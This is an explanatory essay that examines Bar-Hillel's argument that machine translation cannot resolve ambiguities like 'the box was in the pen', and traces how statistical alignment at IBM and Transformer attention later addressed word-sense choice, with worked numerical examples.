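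Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation had found that seeing two words on each side of an ambiguous word reduces the ambiguity almost as much as possible. Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, used this result to explain why human editors could choose so easily among a machine's alternatives. Kaplan's result is about people, who bring everything they know to the five words they see.

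The criticism of Weaver is fair, but it only removes one reason for thinking that the text is enough. Any evidence that the text is not enough has to come from the examples.

The words "little" and "toy" in the toy-box story are clues, since both suggest a child's room. A rule that read "pen" as "playpen" whenever "toy" appeared nearby would get this story right, but it would get "John took a pen from his toy box" wrong. Bar-Hillel had already excluded arbitrary rules of this kind.

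He also gave the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." They contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second. He was arguing against the idea, popular with a group in Cambridge, of choosing meanings with a thesaurus that groups related words. A program that relied only on the association between "pen" and "inkstand" would translate "pen" into French as *plume* in both sentences, and the second translation would be wrong.

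This pair refutes any method that ignores word order, but not every method that relies on the text, because word order is part of the text. For example, a program could follow the rule that "pen" means an enclosure when something is in it and a writing tool when it is in something else. That rule gets both inkstand sentences and the toy box sentence right, but it fails on "The ink was in the pen." Every simple rule of this sort seems to have a counterexample that is fairly easy to find, which is decent evidence that no short list of rules will work. It is not evidence about long lists, or about machines that don't use lists of rules.

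The premise also omits what a machine might have learned beforehand from other texts, such as which words usually appear near each sense of "pen". In this argument, Weaver and Bar-Hillel both discussed only the text being translated. Bar-Hillel had considered something similar in 1951, when he listed the frequencies of word sequences as one kind of knowledge that might resolve ambiguous words. He set it aside because nobody had the figures.

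### The universal encyclopedia

When Bar-Hillel tried the argument on colleagues, they first asked why not simply give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "surely utterly chimerical" and hardly worth discussing.

Bar-Hillel's example turns on the sizes of three objects, but he concluded that a program would need an encyclopedia of everything. Suppose a programmer gives every noun in the dictionary a typical length, say 15 centimetres for a writing pen, 25 for an inkstand, 50 for a toy box and 100 for a playpen, and adds the rule that a container is longer than its contents. This program interprets the toy-box sentence and both inkstand sentences correctly. It isn't arbitrary, since it will also interpret correctly many sentences the programmer never thought of. So the claim that no "imaginable program"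 could determine the meaning of "pen" in this story was already too strong in 1960.

But the program fails on "The pen was in the cup", because a pen sticks out of a cup, and on the sentence about ink, because ink has no length. The programmer can add facts about cups and liquids, but the next sentence will depend on a fact about weather, marriage or banks. No one can say in advance which fact a sentence will require. This unpredictability is the real support for the fourth premise, and it is quite persuasive.

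However, Bar-Hillel's argument shows only that any fact might be needed, not that a machine needs every fact. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, makes this reply on behalf of a group that built translation systems around explicit knowledge of the world. The group accepted that a complete database was unattainable, but held that a partial one could be feasible and useful. Human translators also work without a universal encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, listed the demanding requirements for a good translator: mastery of each of the two languages, good general background knowledge, expertness in the field, and intelligence.

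The fifth premise is that a machine can't have such knowledge. Bar-Hillel defended it by pointing out that someone who knows there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. In this sense, a person knows infinitely many facts. We infer these facts when we need them, since we clearly don't store them all.

If the example is meant as a point about storage, it undermines his argument. No memory could hold an infinite list of facts, but people translate without one, so the infinity of facts can't be what stops a machine from translating. A single stored fact and the ability to compare numbers are enough to derive all the others, and computers of the 1950s compared numbers very well.

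He seems to have noticed this, because he went on to concede that one could envisage a machine making the same inferences. He then objected that there was "so far no serious proposal" for getting a machine to make them when an intelligent person would. This is a much better objection, because a machine that inferred everything it could about the eight chairs would never finish. The hard part is to infer what matters and ignore the rest. But the objection concerns the state of research in 1960, so it supports the view that a solution was not close and gives no reason to think that there would never be one.

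Bar-Hillel's use of the word "encyclopedia" reflects a further assumption. On Nirenburg's reading, he believed that a machine could deal with meaning only through a system of logic, in which rules of inference operate on statements in an artificial notation. Someone would have to supply those statements, and there would be far too many. The objection is weaker if a machine can hold the knowledge it needs in some other form, or can get it without people writing it down. Nothing in the appendix rules this out. Bar-Hillel wrote of what was "imaginable" and of "every conceivable effort", but what people can imagine depends on what they have already seen, which in 1960 was dictionaries and hand-written rules.

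### How often such sentences occur

Bar-Hillel admitted he had "no idea how often" sentences like the one about the toy box occur. He was willing to assume they were rare in some scientific texts, and that a whole article might contain none. He thought this made no difference, because as long as such sentences sometimes occur, anyone who promises the quality of a human translator will need a human editor to catch them.

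Macklovitch calls this part of the argument "logically impeccable" because a system is no longer fully automatic once a person has to settle even a single word. This seems too generous. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average translator, who also gets some sentences wrong, so a machine could make some mistakes and still meet it.

Suppose that in a hundred pages a translator makes 30 mistakes through haste or ignorance, while a machine makes 10 mistakes of the toy-box kind, which it will never learn to avoid, and 12 others, all equally serious. The machine is then better on average, even though the translator would have got those ten sentences right. The sixth premise is therefore true only if such sentences are common enough, or the mistakes bad enough, to outweigh whatever the machine does better. Settling that requires counting the mistakes, which Bar-Hillel had not done.

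So the argument uses "getting such sentences right" in two different senses. A machine would need a universal encyclopedia only if it had to get practically all of them right, but it can match a translator's average by getting enough of them right. The argument depends on both senses, which can't be reconciled without figures for how often the sentences occur.

This gap in the logic admittedly had little practical importance in 1960, because the machines of the time made so many mistakes of every kind that none came close to a human translator's average quality.

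### The "80% fallacy"

Bar-Hillel did offer an estimate for ambiguity in general, as opposed to the kind in his toy-box example. An average sentence in a Russian scientific article had about twenty words. He thought no existing method could reduce the number of words with several possible English translations below five or six per sentence without seriously endangering the quality of the result.

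Researchers had two main methods for choosing among a word's possible meanings. One was to use a special dictionary for each field. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) gives an example from two researchers in California, the German word *Rinde*, which can mean bark, rind, crust or cortex but always means cortex in a paper on brain surgery. The other method was to look at the neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel thought both methods were powerful, and that their success led people to underestimate the problems that remained.

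The arithmetic shows how. In the Paris version of the argument, each of the twenty words has two translations on average. The number of possible versions of the sentence is then

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

or about a million. In 1960 he reduced this to a few tens of thousands, on the grounds that seven or eight of the words would have only one translation. Now suppose that a program settles sixteen of the twenty words and leaves four, with three translations each. The number of versions is

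3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

Going from a million versions to 81 eliminates more than 99.99% of them, but that figure overstates how close the program is to finishing, because the reader wants one version. Counted in words, the program has done sixteen out of twenty, or 80%. Counted in yes-or-no decisions, about a third of the work remains, since picking one version from a million takes twenty decisions and picking one from 81 takes between six and seven. Bar-Hillel's own estimate of five or six unsettled words would leave even more versions, 243 or 729, with three translations for each word.

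He called the mistake another case of the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed from an essay on a different problem. The fallacy is to assume that the remaining 20% will take a quarter as much effort as the first 80%. He expected that last part to take many times as much, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

Some of these claims are much better supported than others. Bar-Hillel's arithmetic is correct, and it is a useful warning against measuring progress by the number of alternatives eliminated. It was also reasonable to guess that the last words would be the hardest, since researchers had solved the easy problems first. But neither the arithmetic nor the seven years of experience is evidence that some words would remain unsolved however much effort was made, and his only support for that claim was the argument about the toy box.

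A large number of versions also doesn't in itself make the choice difficult. In 1951 Bar-Hillel had done a similar calculation for a German sentence of 25 words, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million versions. Erwin Reifler had thought it hopeless to ask an editor to choose among so many. But Bar-Hillel tried it, with the words already in English order, and found the choice rather easy. The editor knows what the sentence is likely to mean and never looks at most of the versions.

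### From "for the time being" to "never" and back

Bar-Hillel had already expressed more modest doubts in 1951. He wrote then that translation could be fully automated only by sacrificing accuracy, because no method existed "for the time being" for determining which meaning of an ambiguous word was intended. He did not expect high accuracy in the foreseeable future.

In 1954 Bar-Hillel was more hopeful, though mainly about machines that worked with an editor. He thought that even a good translation of a scientific paper would not require the full powers of a human brain. He noticed that the German *Schwester* can mean a sister or a nurse, but didn't treat this as a serious obstacle, since the context would presumably make the meaning clear. The machines under discussion could not learn from experience, a restriction he called "temporary".

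By February 1959 Bar-Hillel was certain of his new argument, which he called "a proof" in *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (Bar-Hillel, 1959). When he revised this passage for the 1960 survey, he was a little less sure of the argument, calling it an "almost full-fledged demonstration", but he drew a larger conclusion from it, that FAHQT was ruled out "not only in the near future but altogether".

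Bar-Hillel also made weaker claims in the same survey. The appendix refers only to the "foreseeable future", and the end of the survey says only that nobody knew "at present" how to build machines with the necessary knowledge. Elsewhere he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn in a sophisticated sense, so his doubt did not cover machines that could. He even considered what instructions such machines might need "if and when the time comes" for them to translate. Both "altogether" and "at present" are accurate quotations, but his evidence supports only the weaker claims.

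Bar-Hillel dropped most of these qualifications in April 1962. He wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His new example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A physicist usually knows whether the protons are slow too, and a translator working into French has to know, because *neutrons lents et protons* makes only the neutrons slow. He wrote that no counterpart of the physicist's knowledge could conceivably be available to a computer. But he made a slightly weaker claim about the field, saying it was at an impasse that it was unlikely to leave without "a radical change in the whole approach".

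In his lectures that July, Bar-Hillel argued that machines that learn could not produce high-quality translations either, at least on any principles then known. He called high-quality machine translation "dead" by fixed rules and "still-born" by learning.

The lectures also explain why he changed his mind. Bar-Hillel said he had always known that computers would lack background knowledge, but had hoped that scientists might unintentionally put enough formal clues into their papers for a clever program to manage without it. "Well, it could have been so", he told the audience, "but it just didn't turn out this way." This account makes his "never" look weaker. He had moved to it from "not yet" largely because ten years of work on particular methods had disappointed him, and the toy-box argument put that disappointment into logical form.

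By 1971 Bar-Hillel had admitted that he had used "high quality" too absolutely. He suggested that an unsatisfactory translation might become satisfactory if the reader could ask the computer questions. He still thought that trying to match a good human translator in general had reached a "dead end", but for a different reason. A translator considers who wrote a text, for whom, when and where, and there was no adequate theory of how such things affect meaning. He thought one unlikely "in the near future", so his forecast had a time limit again. He mentioned neither the toy box nor the encyclopedia. He wrote that the field was approximately back where it had started 19 years before, and he had largely returned to his own earlier position as well.

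### What other researchers said

Bar-Hillel's colleagues challenged the weakest premise of his argument when they suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called the suggestion futile, but his only support was the example of the chairs and the absence of a serious proposal. His colleagues had no system to show him. The exchange did not settle whether a machine could be given this knowledge, so it was a poor basis for concluding that good automatic translation was impossible "altogether".

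Some researchers objected to invented examples in general. In one report, which Bar-Hillel attributed to the influence of Kenneth Harper, a RAND consultant, the writer was not much impressed by made-up exceptions to rules drawn from real texts and would count only exceptions that had occurred in print. Bar-Hillel replied that physicists and chemists test a theory by trying as hard as they can to refute it, and he offered to find printed Russian sentences that would defeat any program then available. Each side was right about a different claim, since an invented sentence can refute a rule that is supposed to always work but is almost no evidence of average translation quality.

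Ariadne Lukjanow, who led one of the teams at Georgetown University, made the boldest claim on the other side. She had sorted every Russian word in her collection of chemistry texts into some 300 classes of meaning, and said that this gave a single, adequate translation. In April 1959 a newspaper quoted her as saying that a trial on a randomly chosen article had "proved conclusively" that machine translation was "an accomplished fact". Bar-Hillel was sure that no classification could remove every ambiguity. He predicted that within a week of her publishing the details, anyone who took the trouble could find a sentence from chemistry that her method got wrong.

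He also described a fair test of her claim. An outside body would choose a large and varied set of chemistry texts, and someone would carefully compare the machine's output with a qualified translator's. This is a better test than a single sentence about a toy box, but nobody had carried it out.

Soviet researchers were divided as well. T. M. Nikolayeva, whose group had translated a scientific text from English by computer in 1955, wrote in 1957 that it was premature to speak of the "limits" of machine translation. Barkhudarov and Kolshansky held that whenever a really good translation was needed, the machine could supply only raw material for a human translator.

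In July 1962 Bar-Hillel reported that "rather strong initial negative reactions" to his argument were giving way to agreement, though some colleagues wished he had put it with more restraint. The number of research groups was still growing. In the autumn of 1970 the linguist John Lyons reviewed the question for the US Air Force's feasibility study. He wrote in *The Feasibility of High Quality Machine Translation* that he saw no reason to be more optimistic than the critics had been ten years earlier about building a reliable system for texts of many kinds.

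Lyons added that the skeptics' doubts had very little to do with the speed or capacity of computers, so faster computers did not affect them. This fairly describes the argument as Bar-Hillel meant it, and it holds as long as people have to work out the rules and facts themselves. If a machine could collect what it needed from a large quantity of text, its speed and memory would matter a great deal. Lyons also suggested that a translation system might store facts about the world in its dictionary to deal with ambiguities its designers could foresee, which was a modest version of what Bar-Hillel's colleagues had proposed at the start.

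### Which premises later machines could test

Two of the six premises are that readers find the toy-box sentence clear and that they use their knowledge of the world to understand it. Both are very plausible, and because they are about people, no machine's performance could refute them.

The premises about text, encyclopedias and machines can be tested. If a program resolved the ambiguity in new sentences of this kind using only the surrounding text, a dictionary and a grammar, it would refute the premise that the surrounding text is not enough. A program that did so with patchy knowledge of the world would show that the encyclopedia need not be universal. If a machine acquired very broad knowledge without anyone listing the facts, Bar-Hillel would have been right that translation requires such knowledge but wrong that a computer could not have it.

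Bar-Hillel's argument also assumes that a machine must get sentences like "The box was in the pen" right to match a human translator. A machine's success with that sentence would be little evidence for or against this premise. Whether the premise is true depends on how many mistakes machines and human translators make in ordinary texts, where such sentences may be rare.

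## How statistical translation got round hand-written knowledge

### The routes that Bar-Hillel set aside

People would have to write Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia, but he had earlier named two other ways for a machine to settle the meanings of ambiguous words. In 1951 he wrote that doing this would take either a "learning" organ or the frequencies of all sequences of two words, three words and so on. He pursued neither. Engineers had barely started on learning organs, and no linguist knew the frequencies. German had more than a million words in use, so he expected the two-word sequences alone to number in the billions.

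Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1953) added storage to the list. In *Machine Translation*, he thought that accurate, fully automatic translation would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that made the machine much more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two. He showed no calculation for the storage figure, which was several thousand times the hundreds of millions of bits he estimated for a German–English dictionary. The IBM 701, the computer used in the 1954 demonstration, had a fast memory of about 74,000 bits.

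Trillions of bits of storage no longer looks extravagant. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Smaller models also translate well, so good translation doesn't require trillions of bits. But large language models combine enormous storage with learning, which was one of Bar-Hillel's options. His 1953 claim has held up better than his 1960 one, though it was also much easier to satisfy.

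By 1960 Bar-Hillel doubted that a machine that could not learn would ever translate consistently well. Yet he left "speculations" about learning machines out of his survey, and two years later he called them premature at best. He also warned against overrating statistics. He thought the enthusiasm for them was left over from the early 1950s, when many people expected Shannon's theory of communication to solve most problems of communication.

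Bar-Hillel's practical objection to statistics was better. Some groups proposed that when the rules couldn't settle a choice, the machine should print the most frequent English equivalent, and that users should accept errors in perhaps 5% of sentences. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because the output would read smoothly, leaving readers few clues to which sentences were wrong, and they might act on a mistake. He wanted the machine to give a human editor the alternatives and never to decide "on purely frequential reasons". That danger is still a good reason to be careful with fluent translations, but it has no bearing on how many sentences a machine could get right by using frequencies.

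### Attempts to write the knowledge down

Douglas Lenat tried what Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer as statements in formal logic. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. When he died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of rules and assertions, and his company was still adding to it. Cyc never became the basis of a general translation system. Translation was not its main purpose, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that Bar-Hillel was right about how hard it would be to write an encyclopedia of common sense by hand.

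Researchers in knowledge-based translation, such as Nirenburg's group, set themselves a smaller task. Their programs used a hand-built store of concepts to express the meaning of a sentence in an artificial notation, then produced the translation from that notation. KANT, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, translated manuals for the earth-moving machine maker Caterpillar, whose writers had to use a restricted English with a fixed vocabulary. The knowledge required was manageable because the manuals, like Météo's weather reports, were narrow in scope.

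Knoblock (1996), introducing a set of articles on the dispute, described two camps. One held that high-quality translation needs large knowledge bases. The other, the statistical camp, replied that nobody could build them large enough, but that large collections of translated text already existed. The statistical camp therefore agreed with Bar-Hillel that nobody could write a large enough encyclopedia by hand. They rejected his conclusion because they thought a machine could get what it needed from existing translations.

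### Whether a sentence has a probability

Statistical translation also faced an objection in principle. In 1969, the linguist Noam Chomsky called the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion "under any known interpretation of this term" (quoted in Ney, 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*). According to Ney, most experts in language processing and AI agreed.

Chomsky had given his best-known example in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, but any English speaker can tell that it is grammatical. The same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are ungrammatical. Presumably nobody had used either one before, so anyone who measures probability by past occurrences has to give both a probability of zero. The problem is general, because most sentences longer than a few words are new.

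This is a sound objection to counting whole sentences, but there are other ways to estimate a probability. One is to multiply the probabilities of the words, each given the two words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) ≈ P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₂, wₙ₋₁)

Three-word sequences can be new as well, and a single zero would make the whole product zero. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, explains how his speech recognition group at IBM avoided this. They mixed the frequencies of long and short sequences:

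P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in a large sample of text, and the weights λ add up to 1. A new sequence of familiar words now gets a low probability instead of zero. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested Chomsky's pair of sentences on a model that also grouped words by the words they occur with. Under that model, the grammatical order was about 200,000 times as probable as the reverse.

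A more direct reply is to put the notion to use. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues split 38 short English sentences into loose words and had a computer look for the most probable order for each set. It restored 24 sentences exactly and another 8 with the meaning intact. The six failures included "In our missions research organization has two."

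Chomsky also argued that no model with a fixed, finite memory can capture the grammar of English, because one word can depend on another any distance away. This argument is much stronger, and it applies to models that look back only two words. But it rules out only a complete grammar, and only for models with that kind of memory. A program with an incomplete grammar may still translate most sentences, and a different kind of model may look back further.

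### Translating backwards

The IBM group had worked on speech recognition before translation. In Jelinek's account, the company took up speech recognition in the early 1970s because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. By the mid-1980s, Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer were talking on their walks after lunch about new uses for their methods, and they settled on translation and the stock market. The group began work on translation in 1987. None of its members spoke French, so four of them took a two-week course in New York.

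They chose French because Canadian law requires Parliament's proceedings to appear in English and French. The group obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French. A program that compared sentence lengths then extracted about three million sentence pairs, and about 99% of these were translations of each other.

For a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest probability P(e | f). Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives

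P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and maximise P(e) × P(f | e). Translating from French now requires the probability of the French given the English, which seems backwards, but it splits the work in two. P(f | e), the translation model, measures how well the English words account for the French ones, and it doesn't need to handle grammar well. P(e), the language model, measures how likely the English is, and the group could estimate it from English text alone. For *J'ai faim*, the translation model may well score "I have hunger" higher, but the language model scores "I am hungry" so much higher that its product is larger.

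The translation model has three sets of probabilities, for how many French words an English word produces, which words they are, and where in the sentence they go. In an example from Brown and colleagues, "John does beat the dog" becomes *Le chien est battu par Jean*. "John" produces *Jean*, "does" produces nothing, and "beat" produces the two words *est battu*. *Par* comes from an invisible extra word that the model adds to every English sentence. Multiplying the probabilities of all these steps gives the probability of producing the French sentence in this way.

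There are far too many English sentences for the program to try them all, so it extends the most promising partial translations a word or so at a time. This means it can miss the best translation.

### Guessing and counting

If someone had marked which English word produced each French word, the program could have found the probabilities by counting these links. Nobody had, and the program needed the probabilities to work out the likely links itself. In *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) started with a guess at the probabilities, used it to estimate the links, counted the links to get better probabilities, and repeated the process until the probabilities stopped changing much.

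A simplified version uses two pairs, "the box" with *la boîte* and "the pen" with *la plume*. Suppose that each French word comes from one of the two English words in its pair, and that every English word starts out equally likely to produce any of the three French words. In the first pair, *la* could then come from "the" or "box", so each gets half the credit. The same goes for *boîte* and for both French words in the second pair.

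The next step adds up the credit for each English word. "The" has 1 for *la* (½ from each pair), ½ for *boîte* and ½ for *plume*. Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "Box" has ½ for *la* and ½ for *boîte*, so its probabilities are both 0.5.

In the second round the program has something to go on. "Box" produces *boîte* with probability 0.5 and "the" does so with probability 0.25, so "box" now gets two thirds of the credit for *boîte*. The numbers develop like this:

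| Round | "the" produces *la* | "box" produces *boîte* | "box" produces *la* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With more rounds, the first two columns approach 1 and the last approaches 0. The program has matched *boîte* to "box" from two phrases, without a dictionary, because "the" and *la* occur together twice, which leaves *boîte* for "box".

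In 1990 Brown and colleagues ran a fuller version on 40,000 pairs of sentences, using the 9,000 most common words of each language and estimating about 81 million numbers. They too began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of any English word. By the program's estimates, "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, and "not" usually becomes two words, most often *ne* and *pas*.

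The most probable French translation of "hear" was *bravo*, at 0.992, while all the forms of the ordinary verb *entendre* together had less than 0.01. This is because English-speaking members of the Canadian Parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to show approval, and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" Nobody had entered this fact by hand, and a dictionary-maker might easily have left it out. Stray facts like this made Bar-Hillel despair of compiling an encyclopedia. But the probability is right only for parliamentary debates and would be badly wrong for a novel.

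### Choosing a sense of "pen"

The 1988 paper also suggested choosing among a word's translations by looking for "guide words" elsewhere in the sentence. Suppose, to use invented counts, that a collection of translated text contains 1,000 English sentences with "pen", and the French has *plume* in 900 and *parc* in 100. Nobody has to label the meanings, because the translators did that when they chose the French word.

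| Clue in the English sentence | Among 900 with *plume* | Among 100 with *parc* |
|---|---|---|
| "in the" just before "pen" | 18 (2%) | 40 (40%) |
| "box" | 27 (3%) | 6 (6%) |
| "ink" | 90 (10%) | 0 (treated as 0.1%) |
| "inkstand" | 45 (5%) | 0 (treated as 0.1%) |

The program multiplies the overall share of each translation by the percentages for the clues it finds, as though the clues were independent. For "The box was in the pen", this gives

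*plume*: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.00054
*parc*: 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.0024

The playpen scores more than four times as high as the writing pen, although the program has no information about the size of anything. For "The ink was in the pen", *plume* scores 0.0018 and *parc* scores 0.00004, so the program correctly selects the writing pen in a sentence where the rule about the lengths of containers failed.

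Invented counts can't show how well the method does on real text. But the same procedure works for any ambiguous word in the collection, so it is not one of the arbitrary rules that Bar-Hillel excluded.

But it fails on his other example. For "The inkstand was in the pen", the scores are

*plume*: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0009
*parc*: 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.00004

The program wrongly chooses the writing pen, by more than twenty to one. More text would probably push the odds further toward the wrong answer, because people often mention inkstands and writing pens together and hardly ever put an inkstand in a playpen.

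A reader who has never come across an inkstand in a playpen still understands the sentence correctly, because they know roughly how big the objects are. The counts contain something like this knowledge for boxes, but the program cannot apply it to inkstands, because it treats every word as unrelated to every other. Brown and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own system, which treated *va*, *vais* and *vont* as unrelated words even though they are forms of the same French verb. Getting round this weakness required neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one word to similar words.

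Rare words suffer most from this. Bar-Hillel estimated in 1951 that 10,000 well-chosen German words would cover more than 90% of an average text, but that the remaining words would carry much of the information and be the hardest for a reader to guess.

### The review of 1988

The IBM group submitted its first paper to Coling, an international conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. In his 2009 lecture accepting a lifetime award, Jelinek quoted from an anonymous review dated 1 March 1988. The reviewer granted that Weaver had recognised the validity of a statistical approach as early as 1949, but said the approach "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added that the "crude force of computers is not science".

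The published proceedings of that year's conference in Budapest include the paper by Brown and colleagues, so the organisers evidently accepted it in the end. Jelinek called the review a rejection, and people often say that the conference turned away a great discovery. Because the paper was accepted, the review is weaker evidence of the whole field's opinion, though it is still good evidence of one expert's.

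The reviewer could fairly have complained that the group had no translations from French to English to show. The group admitted this in the paper, when the project was less than a year old, and conceded that only building a machine that translated satisfactorily could answer the "many weighty objections" to its ideas. The reviewer instead relied on history, and got it wrong. Weaver sent out his memorandum in July 1949. Kaplan was still measuring the effect of neighbouring words in November 1950, and a year after that Bar-Hillel set word frequencies aside only for lack of data.

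Brown and colleagues gave the same explanation in 1990. They acknowledged that earlier researchers had raised many theoretical objections, but thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and too little machine-readable text. Computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950. If Brown and colleagues were right, scientists had mistaken a lack of computing power and text for evidence that machine translation was impossible. The later success of their method supports this explanation, though better computers would not have been enough without the technique of repeated guessing and counting.

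### What the method achieved and where it stalled

The early results were poor. In 1990 the group tested their system on 73 new French sentences from the Canadian proceedings, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words. Four translations matched the official English exactly and another 31 were reasonable, a total of 48%. More than a third were ungrammatical. For example, the system produced "You need of the whole benefits available" for a sentence meaning "You need all the help you can get." Still, correcting all the output took 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. The translation model had also been trained on only about 1% of the available text.

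The system improved quickly. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes its successor, Candide. Between the 1992 and 1993 US government tests, Candide's unedited output rose from 0.51 to 0.58 out of 1 for fluency, and from 0.58 to 0.67 for how much of the meaning it conveyed. Human translations scored 0.84 for fluency.

Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, judged that the statistical approach had done better than many sceptics had thought possible but had not equalled Systran, which was built on more than twenty years of hand-written rules. In the 1993 tests, Candide's English was slightly more fluent than Systran's but conveyed less of the meaning. This is a mild case of what Bar-Hillel had feared in 1960, a translation that reads better than its accuracy warrants.

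Statistical systems took more than another decade to displace rule-based ones. Around 2003 researchers began to translate short phrases as units. This handled pairs such as "to go" and *aller*, for which the IBM models had to treat "to" as producing no French word. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, recalls an "early battle of methods" in 2006, when Systran's rule-based system competed with several statistical ones. By the end of 2007 Google had replaced Systran with its own statistical system throughout its translation service.

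*Beyond bitext* (Lopez and Post, 2013) lists the conditions that favoured statistical translation: a large supply of translations, even more text in the target language, formal writing of the same kind as the training text, and a target language whose words hardly change their endings. Translation from French into English meets all of these conditions. But few translations exist for most of the world's languages, and many languages have a great variety of endings, each of which must appear in the training text often enough for the program to gather useful counts.

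Even with plenty of data, the usual systems translated each sentence separately and scored the result using only a few neighbouring words. In the story of Little John, "toy" appears two sentences before "pen", so such a system would never have used it to translate "pen". Longer sequences of words would have helped in theory, but the longer a sequence is, the less likely it is to have appeared in the data. No statistical system translated general text as well as an average qualified translator. Bar-Hillel's conclusion about quality still held when neural networks replaced statistical systems around 2016, although machine translation no longer depended on people to write down the knowledge it required.

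## How neural networks and language models settle ambiguous words

Unlike the statistical programs, a neural network can apply what it learns about boxes to inkstands and use a whole passage to choose a word's meaning. It does both by turning words into lists of numbers.

### From words to numbers

A network first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called a vector. The numbers start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's mistakes. Since "jar" and "vase" appear in similar sentences, similar adjustments help with both, and their vectors end up close together. The network can then apply what it has learned about jars to a rare word such as "inkstand", provided that training on the few sentences containing it has moved its vector near those of "jar" and "vase".

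At this stage "pen" has the same vector in every sentence. The vector probably reflects the writing tool more than the enclosure, because people mention the writing tool more often. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, uses an operation called attention to adjust the vector to fit the sentence.

For each word, the network multiplies the vector by three tables of learned numbers to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what information the word offers to others, and the value is that information. The formula is

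Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ scores every query against every key, with higher scores for better matches. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming huge when the keys have many entries. For each word, softmax replaces every score s with eˢ and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much of each value goes into the result.

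Take the three words "box in pen", and let each query, key and value be a single number, so that √d is 1. Suppose positive values push towards the enclosure and negative ones towards the writing tool. If the query for "pen" is 2, the sums are:

| Word | Key | Score (2 × key) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.00 |
| in | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
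| pen | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |

The total is 2.24. The network adds this to the number it already had for "pen", say −1, and gets 1.24, which favours the enclosure meaning. If "ink" replaces "box", with the same key but a value of −3, the result is −2.75, which strongly favours the writing tool.

These numbers are invented, and a real network has no single number that stands for "enclosure". It also runs many attention operations in parallel in each of dozens of layers. The multiple layers matter for Bar-Hillel's pair of inkstand sentences, which contain the same words in a different order. A Transformer uses each word's position, so an early layer can mark "pen" as the container or the contents, and a later layer can combine that mark with the vector for "inkstand". *Machine Translation: Early Criticisms Revisited* (Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, 2024) notes that researchers have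 found information about grammatical structure in attention.

### How facts about size get in

A language model is trained to predict text, and nobody programs in the sizes of objects. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. The penalty is 2.3 if p was 0.1 and 0.7 if it was 0.5. The program shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process on an enormous quantity of text.

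After the words "They couldn't get the wardrobe into the", the next word might well be "lift" or "van", but it is hardly ever "envelope". A model predicts such sentences better if its vectors for wardrobes, vans and envelopes contain something that works like size. Although few people have ever written that a toy box is larger than a fountain pen, they do write about pens in pockets, toys in boxes and toddlers in pens, and training on each such sentence changes the model's numbers a little. When the model later translates, it uses those numbers rather than a list of sizes.

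Bar-Hillel worried about how a machine would store facts and how it would draw the right inference at the right moment. Training addresses both problems at once, because storing a fact about size reduces the model's prediction error only if the model uses the fact where it helps predict a word.

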